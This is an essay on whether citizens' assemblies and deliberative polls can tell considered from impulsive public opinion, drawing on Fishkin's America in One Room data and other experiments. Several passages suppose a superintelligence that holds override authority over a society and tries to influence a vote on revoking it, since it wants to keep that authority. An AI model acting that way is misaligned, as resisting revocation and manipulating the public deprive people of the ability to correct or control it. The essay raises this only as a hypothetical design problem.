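# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as filters separating considered from impulsive opinion

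## What would it mean for a public's opinion to be considered?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are ways of finding out what ordinary people think about a public question once they have studied it. The organisers pick people by lot, give them information, let them talk to one another and to experts, and record their opinions at the end. Ireland has used such a body on abortion, South Korea on nuclear power and Mongolia on its constitution. Advocates think the opinions of the few hundred participants show what the whole public would say on reflection. If they are right, such a body could work as a filter, separating the opinions people would keep after thinking from the ones they would drop.

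A society most needs a way to separate considered from impulsive opinion when it has deliberately limited its own future choices. Suppose a majority sets up an arrangement to guard against a temptation it expects to feel later, and years afterward a new majority wants to end it. The new majority may have learned something, or it may be feeling the very temptation the arrangement was meant to guard against. The votes would look the same in either case, and people who are feeling a temptation often sincerely say that they have learned something.

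Many writers have described constitutions as self-binding of this sort. Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound*, cites an early version in Spinoza, who noted that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. The usual model is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens and ordered them to ignore his later pleas. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why that case is easy. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and expects to be out of his mind when he wants to cancel it, so there is no doubt which decision is really his. Kis then takes up the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection that members of a political community disagree in good faith, and a later majority may simply hold different views from the earlier one, without anyone being out of their mind. In that case the founders'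 opinion has no special claim to be the community's genuine opinion. Waldron's objection doesn't rule out that a majority sometimes gives in to temptation, but someone then has to distinguish that from good-faith disagreement, and can't do so just by checking which decision came first.

The hardest version of the problem is hypothetical because it involves a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. No such system exists. Suppose a society had given one the power to set aside the society's later choices (override authority), and a later majority decided to withdraw that power (a revocation). Someone would then have to judge whether the change of mind was genuine, possibly while the superintelligence tried to influence the answer.

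The ordinary view of considered opinion goes back at least to *The Federalist 63* (1788), where Madison held that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail in the end, but that passion, the prospect of an illicit advantage, or deception by self-interested men can lead a people to call for measures it will later be the first to condemn. His remedy was a senate that would delay such measures until the public had recovered its judgment. On this account, an impulsive measure is one the public later regrets, which is a sensible test but one that nobody can apply on the day of the vote.

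The political scientist James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, wants to keep Madison's idea of refining the public's views but change the body that refines them. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, finds the precedent in Athens. After the disasters of the Peloponnesian War, the Athenians stopped letting their Assembly make law by itself, which put a brake on snap votes. A panel of ordinary citizens drawn by lot first had to spend a day hearing the case for and against each proposal, which became law only if a majority of the panel approved it.

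### How a mini-public works

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are both called mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people chosen by lot (sortition) to learn about, discuss and judge a public question. Chance alone can easily produce a small group with too many graduates or too few young people, so organisers usually add quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region.

A deliberative poll is a mini-public, usually of several hundred people, whose members answer a survey before and after a short period of briefing and discussion and never have to agree on anything. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, which met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. The organisers drew names from the British electoral register and interviewed 869 people, 74 per cent of those they approached. They invited them all to the weekend, offering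 expenses, a good hotel and £50, and 301 came. Participants received a booklet beforehand with the main proposals and the arguments on each side. On the Saturday they talked for three and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators, questioned panels of experts for three hours, and returned to their groups for another hour. On the Sunday they questioned MPs from the three main parties, met in their groups one last time, and filled in the same questionnaire as at the start. The format has changed little since. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and Schiavelli's *The Story of America in One Room* follows 526 American voters through nearly the same steps in 2019.

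A citizens' assembly uses the same kind of lottery and also moves from learning to discussion, but it is usually smaller than a deliberative poll (about 50 to 200 people) and takes much longer. Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, put the typical length at 20 to 30 days, spread over a series of weekends, compared with two or three days for a deliberative poll. At the end, the members vote on recommendations, normally in public. Designers of deliberative polls avoid such votes because they worry about group pressure, and instead add up the answers to private questionnaires. In a citizens' jury, which is smaller still, a dozen or two people meet for a few days and write a joint statement.

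Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies have different strengths as filters. A poll measures changes in opinion by asking the same people the same questions before and after deliberation, with a sample large enough for statistical analysis, but the organisers write the questions. An assembly has time to discover that a question was badly put, and its members can recommend an option nobody had listed beforehand. However, its sample is smaller, and its members reach their verdict in front of one another.

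Opinions may change between the first survey and the last for reasons other than deliberation, such as a scandal in the news. Researchers can check for this with a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys but do not take part. If their opinions change as much as the participants' do, the news is probably the cause. The 1994 Manchester poll had no true control group, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, because its organizers did not randomly assign people to attend or stay at home. Several later polls came close by interviewing a separate random sample at about the time the participants were finishing. But even a perfect control group can show only that the whole experience changed people's opinions, not which part of it did. That experience begins with the invitation, and many of the Manchester participants had started following the news on crime weeks before they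 arrived.

### What the public would think

An ordinary poll costs much less than a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll. The main reason not to settle for one comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. His *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

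People may change their minds in two years, but if their opinions had been gradually evolving, their third answers should have been closer to their second than to their first. Instead, Converse could predict the third answer just as well from the first as from the second. The only plausible model that fitted this pattern divided the public into people whose opinion never moved and people who answered at random each time. If 30 people in 100 have fixed views and the other 70 toss a coin, about 65 will give the same answer twice. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, the fit was almost perfect, and by Converse's estimate fewer than one person in five had a real opinion. Other questions fitted a little less well, probably because a few people had really changed their minds. Converse later called the random answers non-attitudes.

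A steady majority in the polls may not show what a public thinks, because most of the people in it may have no view. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 firmly oppose some arrangement, 10 firmly favour it, and the other 70 answer at random and split evenly. Every poll will then show 55 per cent against, year after year, but 35 of those 55 people will have no view.

Converse argued that bad questions did not explain the unstable answers, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview answered the same questions much more consistently. Luskin and colleagues think later evidence of how little people know about politics has more or less settled the dispute. They suspect, though, that thin opinions are more common than no opinion at all, and this seems the safer reading. But people do invent opinions. In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin recalls a survey in which Americans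 gave their views on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Such answers need not mean that people are stupid, since a busy person with one vote among millions has little reason to study electricity policy, a situation the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance.

Luskin and colleagues describe a deliberative poll as an attempt at a glimpse of a "hypothetical public", one that is better informed and more engaged than the real one. Fishkin wrote in a 1991 book, quoted in Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please*, that the poll "models what the public would think" given a better chance to assess the questions. Stanford goes further and says the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach. These claims differ in strength. A glimpse can be unclear and a model can be wrong in known ways, but Stanford's claim is a prediction about a deliberation by the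 whole public that never takes place.

Fishkin says this "hypothetical inference" is both the method's merit and its vulnerability. It requires a sample that resembles the public, in its opinions as well as its demographics, and good conditions for thinking. Organisers can check the resemblance fairly well, because they survey people before inviting them and can compare those who come with those who don't. Good conditions are harder to verify. Fishkin asks whether participants gained knowledge, whether the discussion avoided distortions, and whether identifiable reasons lie behind the final opinions. He rightly doesn't treat opinion change as a mark of success, since a public that thinks hard and keeps its original opinion has also given a considered answer.

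A deliberative poll selects its participants at random, but its organisers choose the briefing booklet and the experts. Although three hundred participants are a decent sample of a public, one weekend can't show whether they would have reached the same opinions with a different booklet and different experts.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) examines how the two requirements are related. She describes mini-publics as promising both a filter, which improves opinions, and a mirror, which reflects the people. She criticises the proposal to let such bodies make binding decisions, and argues that the case for the filter does not support the case for the mirror, or vice versa. If good judgement were all that mattered, organisers might do better to add foreign experts, or to exclude anyone likely to be biased, as courts do with juries. Neither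 change would suit a test of whether a public has really changed its mind, because the aim is to learn what these people would think, with the values they have, rather than what a panel of wiser strangers would think.

### Five things "considered" can mean

Much of the disagreement about these bodies comes from running together several things that people mean by a considered opinion.

A considered opinion may mean an informed one. In a 2003 deliberative poll on American foreign policy, which Fishkin describes in *Nation in a Room*, 19 per cent of participants knew at the start that foreign aid took up one per cent of the federal budget or less. By the end 64 per cent did, and a majority for cutting aid had become a majority for increasing it. But being informed in the useful sense takes more than factual knowledge. It means knowing the main arguments on each side. Before a Danish deliberative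 poll on the euro, supporters of the currency learned the facts that helped their side, and opponents did the same. Both groups knew more than before, but neither encountered the other's case until the weekend of the poll.

An opinion may also be responsive to reasons, meaning it would change if the reasons for it turned out to be wrong. This is different from being informed, because someone can know the figures on foreign aid and still hold a view that none of them could have changed.

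Another criterion is coherence, or how well an opinion fits with the person's other opinions. Converse studied this under the name "constraint". Coherence is distinct from stability over time. Converse pointed out that an opinion that changes at random cannot fit reliably with the person's other opinions, but a perfectly stable one may still conflict with them.

Finally, an opinion may be considered in the sense that it is free of manipulation. Fishkin asks what the will of the people amounts to when someone has deceived them. Even a stable opinion can result from manipulation. Madison noticed that people spread over a large country are less prone to sudden passions but may remain longer under the influence of misrepresentations.

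Suppose a woman has wanted foreign aid cut for twenty years because she once read in a newspaper that it takes a quarter of the budget, and she would rather spend the money on hospitals. Her opinion is stable and coherent, and it is responsive to evidence because she would drop it if she saw the real figure. But it is uninformed, and if the newspaper misled her deliberately, it is also the product of manipulation. Her neighbour learns the real figure on Saturday from a campaigner who says nothing false but leaves out everything that weakens the case for aid. By Sunday he wants aid doubled. He has the facts she lacks and a reason for his view, but he has heard only one side, and nobody knows whether his opinion will last.

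A considered opinion is one that a person holds after meeting the relevant facts and the main arguments on each side, and that responds to them. An impulsive opinion reflects a passing mood, a slogan or a lack of thought, and would change with information and discussion. Coherence and stability are evidence that an opinion is considered, but not proof. A considered opinion may properly change a week later if the facts do, and it may be mistaken, since careful people get things wrong. Manipulation is hard to detect because it can leave the other signs of a considered opinion in place. A skilled manipulator could give someone true facts, decent reasons and a coherent, lasting view while keeping other facts and arguments from them. Surveys can partly measure knowledge, coherence and stability, but to detect manipulation, an investigator also has to know how the person formed the opinion.

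### Two ways for a filter to fail

A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll can pass an impulsive opinion as considered, or reject a considered opinion as impulsive. In the hypothetical case, the first error would remove the safeguard in the situation it was designed for. The second would keep people under an authority they had decided, on reflection, to end.

Psychiatry has a small-scale version of the same dilemma. Some patients with illnesses that come and go sign a Ulysses contract while they are well, asking doctors to treat them later even if they then refuse. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, would have doctors honour the contract unless there is enough evidence that the patient has genuinely changed their mind. Australian states have different rules, according to *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment*. In Western Australia, such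 a directive lapses once the person changes their mind about the treatment. In South Australia, a person can declare the directive irrevocable, and objections will not then end it unless the person shows a conscious wish to override that clause. The Western Australian rule will seldom trap a patient who has reconsidered, but it offers little help to one who is relapsing. The South Australian rule gives the relapsing patient more protection and is more likely to hold someone to a decision they have reconsidered.

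However strict a test for considered opinion is, it will accept some impulsive opinions or reject some considered ones. A test that requires high knowledge scores, consistent answers and a year of stability will accept few impulsive opinions, but it will also reject the opinions of many people who have sound reasons but don't remember figures well. Making the test stricter reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, while better evidence helps reduce both.

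Delay can make the trade-off less painful. Standing and Lawlor borrow an example from Gerald Dworkin, in which someone stops a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge, checks whether he knows about the damage, and lets him go on if he does. Waldron likewise thinks a delaying procedure is enough to deal with outbreaks of public hysteria. A wrongful rejection then only means a wait, provided that waiting does little harm and the source of the confusion goes away. That second condition is met when a ship sails out of range of the Sirens, but not when the source is a superintelligence that wants to keep its authority, since it would still be there for the second vote.

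## How far do opinions move, and do they stay moved?

One of the fullest tests of both questions was America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Fishkin's team at Stanford ran it with the survey organisation NORC and a non-profit called Helena. The 526 participants, all registered American voters, discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The poll is useful here because the team asked about issues that bitterly divide Americans, used a control group, and surveyed participants and controls again the following year, in the middle of a presidential campaign.

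Of the 526 participants, 523 stayed to the end. The control group was 844 people from the same NORC panel.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), once when first contacted and again just before they left. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) class 26 of these as extremely polarised. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 per cent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. In each party, most of the members who took a side also had to be on the same side as those at the party's end of the scale. One would least expect a weekend of discussion to change opinions on these proposals.

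### What a weekend changed

The two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20 of those 22, the change was statistically significant when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with the control group, whose opinions hardly moved. The 20 include a proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

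Some of the shifts were very large. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to come back legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent. One Democratic presidential candidate was promoting "baby bonds", a plan for the government to start a savings fund for every newborn child, but support among Democrats fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Democratic support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour also fell, from 82 to 59 per cent, after participants from different parts of the country raised the concern that a single figure ignored local conditions.

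Not everyone moved towards the middle. Democratic opposition to cutting the number of refugees rose from 58 to 75 per cent, and the parties converged on that question only because Republican support for the cut fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The parties moved slightly apart on a Green New Deal, and they came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised at the start.

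Percentages can also make a change look bigger than it was, because someone who slips from 6 to 5 on the 0 to 10 scale drops out of the count of supporters just like someone who goes from 10 to 0. On the question about undocumented immigrants, the average Republican went from 7.9 to 5.3. That is about a quarter of the scale, which is a lot for one weekend, but the average Republican still left Dallas more or less neutral, not opposed.

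Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would happen without deliberation, because a person at 10 can only move down, and slightly careless answers will sometimes be lower the second time. But the same was true of people in the control group who started at the extremes, and the participants' movement was still significant compared with theirs on every proposal. Participants also warmed to the other party on a "thermometer" question, Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 14, while the control group's ratings did not change.

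Opinions can move a long way in four days, even on questions where most people seem immovable. The size of a shift doesn't show whether information, discussion or the company of the group caused it. It also doesn't show whether the shift was considered, since a good salesman can change opinions just as much in a weekend.

### Ten months later

In July 2020, shortly before the party conventions, the team asked both groups the 26 polarised questions again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) turn each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores. A minus sign marks a move to the left.

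| Issue area | Before | Last day | Ten months later | Change by last day | Change after ten months | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | −1.17 | −0.34 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | −1.00 | −0.16 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | +0.53 | +0.07 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | −0.23 | −0.22 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | −0.13 | +0.07 | none |
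| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | −0.27 | −0.09 | 33% |

Over the next ten months, the biggest shift, on immigration, shrank by more than two thirds, and the shifts on foreign policy and the economy shrank by over four fifths. On the environment, participants had moved slightly to the left in Dallas but ended up slightly to the right of where they began. Health was the exception. Almost all of that change lasted, but it was small, and the Covid-19 pandemic began during those ten months, which gave everybody new reasons to think about health care.

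The overall figures understate how far opinions moved because the shift to the right on the economy cancels out much of the shift to the left elsewhere. If one ignores direction and weights each area by its number of proposals, the average shift on the last day was about 0.56 points. Ten months later, less than a quarter of that remained, about 0.13 points.

Even this may overstate how much of the change lasted. The control group's opinions also changed between September 2019 and July 2020, and when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants' remaining change with the control group's, the weekend's long-term effect disappeared. The warmer feelings between the parties faded in much the same way.

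In Dallas, people in the broad middle who began more conservative tended to move left, and those who began more liberal tended to move right. By July both groups had returned a good part of the way. So the averages are not the result of many people keeping their new opinions while others swung back past their old ones, at least when people are grouped by starting position.

### The puzzle of the 2020 vote

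The team surveyed both groups again in October 2020, just before the presidential election, and found a large difference in voting intentions, even though the earlier results had suggested that a deliberative weekend leaves almost no trace. Among the participants, 59.5 per cent intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group the gap was 3.8 points, close to the actual result.

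Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. They argue that taking part made people more engaged citizens, who then followed the campaign and made up their minds differently. Some direct evidence supports this. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls did and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They also became better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. This improvement had not appeared by the last day in Dallas but had by the following July, so they seem to have kept learning on their own. The changes were concentrated among people with scores between about 3 and 5, who had been the least engaged at the start.

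The comparison behind the 28.2 points is weaker than it looks because the two groups differed from the start. People who agree to spend four days in Dallas are bound to differ from people who agree to fill in a questionnaire. The share with no education beyond high school was 11 points lower among participants than among controls, the share of white people 8 points lower, and the share of homeowners 9 points lower. Participants also started about a third of a point further to the left on the policy score, which is more than the overall shift the weekend produced. Most of these differences would lead one to expect more Biden voters among participants even without deliberation.

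Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so the gap did not arise because Trump voters dropped out of one group. But an imbalance that was there from the start can still distort a comparison. For a more informative check, they used the control group to build a statistical model that predicted each person's vote in October 2020 from September 2019 data such as education, race, income, party, policy score and opinions of both candidates. They then applied the model to the participants. It was about right for most of them, so they planned to vote much as similar people who had stayed at home did. The exception was again the middle group, whose members favoured Biden more than the model predicted, especially those with scores between 4 and 5.

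So much of the difference between 28.2 and 3.8 probably reflects who the participants were. The middle group is the main place to look for the weekend's own effect, and the paper's estimates of how it worked are modest. Moving to the left in Dallas raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points across the whole sample and by about 5 in the middle group, whereas Biden's share of the vote was 15 points higher among participants than among controls. Paying attention to the campaign, feeling worth listening to, and knowing more about politics each raised the chance of voting by 1 to 2.5 points, but none of them had a clear effect on the choice of candidate.

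This explanation has a problem, because the only clear path to a Biden vote was through changes in policy opinions, and those changes had mostly disappeared three months before the October survey. Fishkin and colleagues treat the size of a person's shift in Dallas as a sign of how deeply that person had deliberated, and deep engagement might well outlast the opinions it produced. Alternatively, some people may already have been losing patience with Trump in 2019, which made them readier both to move left in Dallas and to vote for Biden. The method assumes there is no such hidden factor, and the survey data can't rule one out.

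It still seems likely that the weekend had some lasting effect on engagement. The estimates changed little when the team included only people whose voting it could confirm from public records. But to judge whether the last day's results show what a public really thinks, we need to know whether participants kept their considered opinions, not whether they became keener voters.

### Other deliberative polls

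The Dallas participants may have returned to their old positions faster because the election year was unusually vicious. Later editions of America in One Room provide a little evidence about this.

In 2023 more than 500 voters discussed election rules by video, with an automated moderator, over a weekend or its equivalent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up gives their opinions three months later, again with a control group. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50 to 65 per cent during the event, then fell to 58. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at the polls rose from 49 to 72 per cent, then fell to 59. Support for ranked-choice voting (listing candidates in order of preference) in congressional primaries rose from 44 to 53 per cent, then fell to 49. Roughly half of each of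 these gains remained, while smaller gains for election audits and non-partisan election officials had not faded at all.

The lab concludes that the changes largely persisted, and compared with 2019 they did. However, its summary presents only changes that were still significant after three months, so it describes the best cases rather than the typical one. The follow-up also came much sooner, after three months instead of ten. If a large shift can lose half its size in three months and still be significant, the losses after Dallas seem less likely to have been peculiar to the 2020 campaign. The subject may also have mattered. Few people have argued for years with their relatives about who should audit ballots, so they may have less of an old opinion to return to.

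A larger online poll on climate and energy in 2021 had 962 participants and 661 controls. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found significant changes on 66 of its 72 questions, nearly all towards doing more about climate change. A year later, just before the 2022 congressional elections, participants who said that climate mattered to their vote were much more likely than other participants to want a Democratic Congress. In the control group, the importance of climate made almost no difference. The researchers found no such contrast between the groups for crime or threats to democracy, which nobody had discussed at the event. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the Biden margin, because it is tied to the subject of the discussion. But it concerns how much weight people gave to climate when they voted, which could increase even if their opinions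 on particular policies slipped back. In Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, an audience member asked whether participants return to their old opinions once they are back in their bubbles, and the organisers replied that they do "to some degree".

The newest results add little on persistence. After a deliberative poll in July 2024, Siu, one of Fishkin's co-authors, surveyed more than 400 first-time voters again before and after that year's election and reports "some persistent opinion changes". At the Pennsylvania edition, held in Philadelphia in June 2025, Democratic support for requiring voters to show a government photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship rose from under half to 57 per cent, according to Votebeat (2025). That figure was measured at the end of the event, as were the Dallas figures that later shrank.

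All of this evidence comes from people who run deliberative polls and believe in them. That is a reason to trust their report of the 2019 reversion, which they had no incentive to find, and to be slightly more cautious about the favorable results from 2023.

### Which opinion is the public's?

Fishkin and colleagues accept that the opinions reverted but deny that this matters for a public consultation. They say the purpose of convening a sample is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news sources and hear new, perhaps one-sided, arguments as events unfold. Fishkin and colleagues see reversion as a problem only for the larger ambition of making a whole society more deliberative.

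This defence has considerable merit. A jury's verdict is no worse if, ten months later, some jurors have forgotten the evidence and adopted a relative's opinion. Fishkin could also make more of the fact that participants went home to people who had not been in Dallas. If the whole country had spent the weekend the same way, their friends would have heard the same arguments, and the pull of the old opinions might have been much weaker. The method is meant to show what a whole public would think, so the drift of five hundred isolated people is not strong evidence against it.

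Madison's test is that a measure is impulsive if the people later condemn it. That test counts less clearly against the Dallas opinions than it first seems to, because Madison relied on time to cool people down, and July of a presidential election year is no calmer than a September weekend with trained moderators.

But the comparison with a jury assumes that people went back because they forgot their reasons, and other explanations fit the same numbers. The weekend itself may have created a mood. Participants spent several days in the same groups of about thirteen, being listened to and followed by the national press, and a person might well leave such an event feeling more generous towards refugees than they will a fortnight later. An opinion that rests on a passing mood is impulsive, even if the mood is kind and the opinion was formed at a deliberative poll. People may also have learned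 something. A pandemic and a sudden recession began between the two surveys, and these could reasonably have changed someone's mind about trade or immigration. In that case the July opinion would be the more considered one.

Fishkin and colleagues tested how well policy scores from each date predicted which candidate people voted for, using participants and controls together. The scores from July 2020 predicted votes best, as one would expect of the most recent ones. The link was stronger for participants than for controls, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had become better at voting according to their policy views. The scores from the last day of the weekend were the worst predictors, slightly worse even than those from before it. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that participants voted according to their last-day opinions.

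A fairly inexpensive follow-up could separate some of these explanations: the organisers could send half of the participants the briefing material again before the later survey. If those people returned to their last-day opinions, they had probably abandoned them because they forgot the arguments. If they reread the arguments and their opinions stayed the same, either the weekend had added something besides arguments or later events had changed the case. Without such a test, a shift on immigration that shrinks from 1.17 points to 0.34 could mean that participants forgot good reasons for their new opinions or that they regained their better judgment.

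Fishkin's reply is therefore reasonable for decisions that are easy to revisit, but not for ones that are hard to undo. A government that wants advice on next year's energy policy can act on the last-day opinions and ask again if they turn out to have been a passing mood. When a decision is hard to undo, people will live under it with the opinions they hold ten months and ten years later. Suppose a mini-public is asked whether to revoke a superintelligence's override authority. If its members favour revocation on Sunday but have drifted back by the next summer, a society that acted on Sunday's result has given up its safeguard for an opinion that even the people who formed it no longer hold. If the society waits for opinions to settle, the outcome will depend on what the members hear after they go home, some of which may come from the superintelligence.

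## What moves people: information, discussion or pressure from the group?

The control group's opinions hardly changed in the Dallas poll, so something in those four days changed the participants' opinions. Whether the new opinions were more considered depends on what it was. Suppose a man arrives wanting undocumented immigrants to go home and leaves opposed to the idea. He may have reconsidered because another participant pointed out a consequence he had overlooked, or he may only have conformed because he noticed that the twelve other people at his table found his view distasteful. The questionnaire would record the same change in either case.

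Someone who adopts an opinion to fit in is responding to the group rather than to facts and arguments, and would have reached a different opinion in a group that made the same arguments but leaned the other way. Such an opinion will probably fade once the group disperses, so conformity is another possible explanation for the drift back after Dallas. The distinction between conformity and persuasion is slightly blurred, because other people's disagreement can be evidence. If a participant finds that a dozen sensible people have heard the same case and nearly all reject her conclusion, she has a reason to check her thinking. That reason is weak, though, if each of them is also taking cues from the others.

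To find out what changes people's opinions, researchers have to include one part of the event for some participants and withhold it from others. They seldom do, because an organiser who has gathered a sample of the public to advise a government doesn't want to give half of them a worse event.

### How much of the change happens in the room?

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, avoided this difficulty by varying only the order of events. In March 2002 they held a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, on whether the regional airport should offer more flights and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses with one another. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came. The researchers divided them at random into sixteen small groups. On Saturday morning eight groups discussed the airport and eight discussed tax sharing,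 and in the afternoon they swapped. Everyone answered the same questions when first contacted, halfway through Saturday, and at the end of the weekend.

By the halfway point, all the participants had received the invitation and briefing material, had a chance to talk about both issues at home, and met their group over dinner. They differed only in which issue they had discussed that morning. If the sessions themselves change opinions, people should have moved further on that issue by then.

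The researchers measured views on tax sharing on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores meant more support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and less for purely local control. People who had spent the morning discussing the subject moved up by 0.31, about a sixth of the scale, while the others moved by −0.01. Over the rest of the weekend, the others discussed it too and moved up by 0.32, while the first group moved up by only another 0.09.

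On the airport issue, by contrast, the half who had discussed it by the midpoint had moved by 0.17 and the other half by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither half moved after that. Most of the small change probably came before the weekend, from reading the briefing material or talking to friends and family.

Farrar and colleagues think familiarity explains the contrast. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. Participants began better informed about the airport, answering 39 per cent of the factual questions on it correctly, compared with 25 per cent of those on tax sharing. Good public debate about a familiar issue leaves most people close to the opinion they would hold with full information, while bad debate leaves many entrenched far from it, and a weekend is too short to change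 their minds. An organiser would see little movement in either case, and could not tell from that alone whether the opinions were considered or merely stubborn.

The explanation is plausible, but participants in New Haven discussed only two issues, which differed in more than newspaper coverage. It also fits the Dallas results badly, because immigration was one of the most familiar subjects to Americans in 2019, yet opinions on it moved by more than a tenth of the scale. A society deciding whether to revoke an override authority would presumably have been arguing about it for years. The New Haven results suggest that opinions in a mini-public would move little on that question, but the Dallas results suggest they could move more.

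The New Haven sessions also changed how people's rankings of the options fitted together. This matters because majority preferences among three or more options can be circular. If a third of voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the winner depends on which pair is put to a vote. This cannot happen if all the options lie on a single line, say from no sharing to compulsory sharing, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked.

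Farrar and colleagues calculated the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fitted one such line. Over the weekend it rose from 52 to 80 per cent on tax sharing, but only from 77 to 81 per cent on the airport. The increase on tax sharing again came mostly when people discussed the topic. In the first half, the proportion rose by 21 points among those who discussed it that morning and by 7 among the others. In the second half, it rose by 21 points among the others and fell by 2 in the morning group. So participants came to see what the choice was about without having to agree on the answer. They may have worked this out for themselves, but Farrar and colleagues allow that participants may simply have picked up the ordering that politicians and officials use.

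Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. The experiment therefore shows that the sessions affected participants' opinions on one issue, but not whether their neighbours or the experts persuaded them.

In January 2000, an Australian citizens' jury considered the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the Queensland rainforest beside a coral reef. The jurors visited the site, heard briefings and questioned witnesses before discussing the matter formally. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), found that attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the discussion. Jurors who had worried about the reef, tourism or access for remote towns became less worried. During the formal discussion, a change of similar size occurred on only one statement, that any decision about the track would leave the juror worse off.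 Three quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason for changing their minds.

Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that much of deliberation is private thought, which they call "deliberation within". If they are right, mini-publics depend less on group discussion than their advocates suppose, and group pressure has less opportunity to distort the results.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the psychologist Hugo Mercier question this conclusion in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (2012), because jurors also talked a great deal during the information phase, over lunch and tea and when deciding what to ask the witnesses. Nobody recorded these conversations. The questionnaire had also led jurors to think of that phase as "information", which may have influenced their account of what changed their minds. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that ordinary conversation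 was not new, since people had been arguing about the track in public for years. But jurors who know they will soon have to defend a view may listen more carefully to witnesses and to one another. If so, cancelling the discussion would also have reduced the thinking that came before it.

Another weakness of the Queensland study is that the information always came first, when there were more opinions left to change, and with only one jury, researchers could not test the reverse order. I would therefore give its result less weight than New Haven's, where researchers randomly assigned who discussed which topic. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, however, because questioning experts counts as part of the "session" in New Haven and as "information" in Queensland. Perhaps people in both places changed their minds mainly while questioning experts.

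### Would a good film do as well?

If information accounts for most of the change in people's opinions, a government could save a lot of money by sending everybody a balanced film. An experiment in Tanzania comes close to testing this. The country had found natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP, and Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, wanted to know what ordinary people would do with the money. They interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods. In half of these places, chosen at random, they showed a film of about thirty minutes to seven of the ten people interviewed in each. The film set out the arguments for and against the main policies, and politicians from all three major parties had helped to approve the script. The researchers then invited 401 of the 702 viewers, again chosen at random,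 to two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came.

The table compares two groups, people who saw only the film and people who were also invited to the event, with people in places where nobody saw the film. It gives shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions varied at the start. A shift of 0.27 would move a person from the middle of the public to about the 61st percentile.

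| Subject | Film only | Film and event |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the gas rather than using it for cheap energy at home | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Saving the revenue rather than spending it | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Paying revenue directly to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spending on health and education rather than infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Publishing contracts and independent oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
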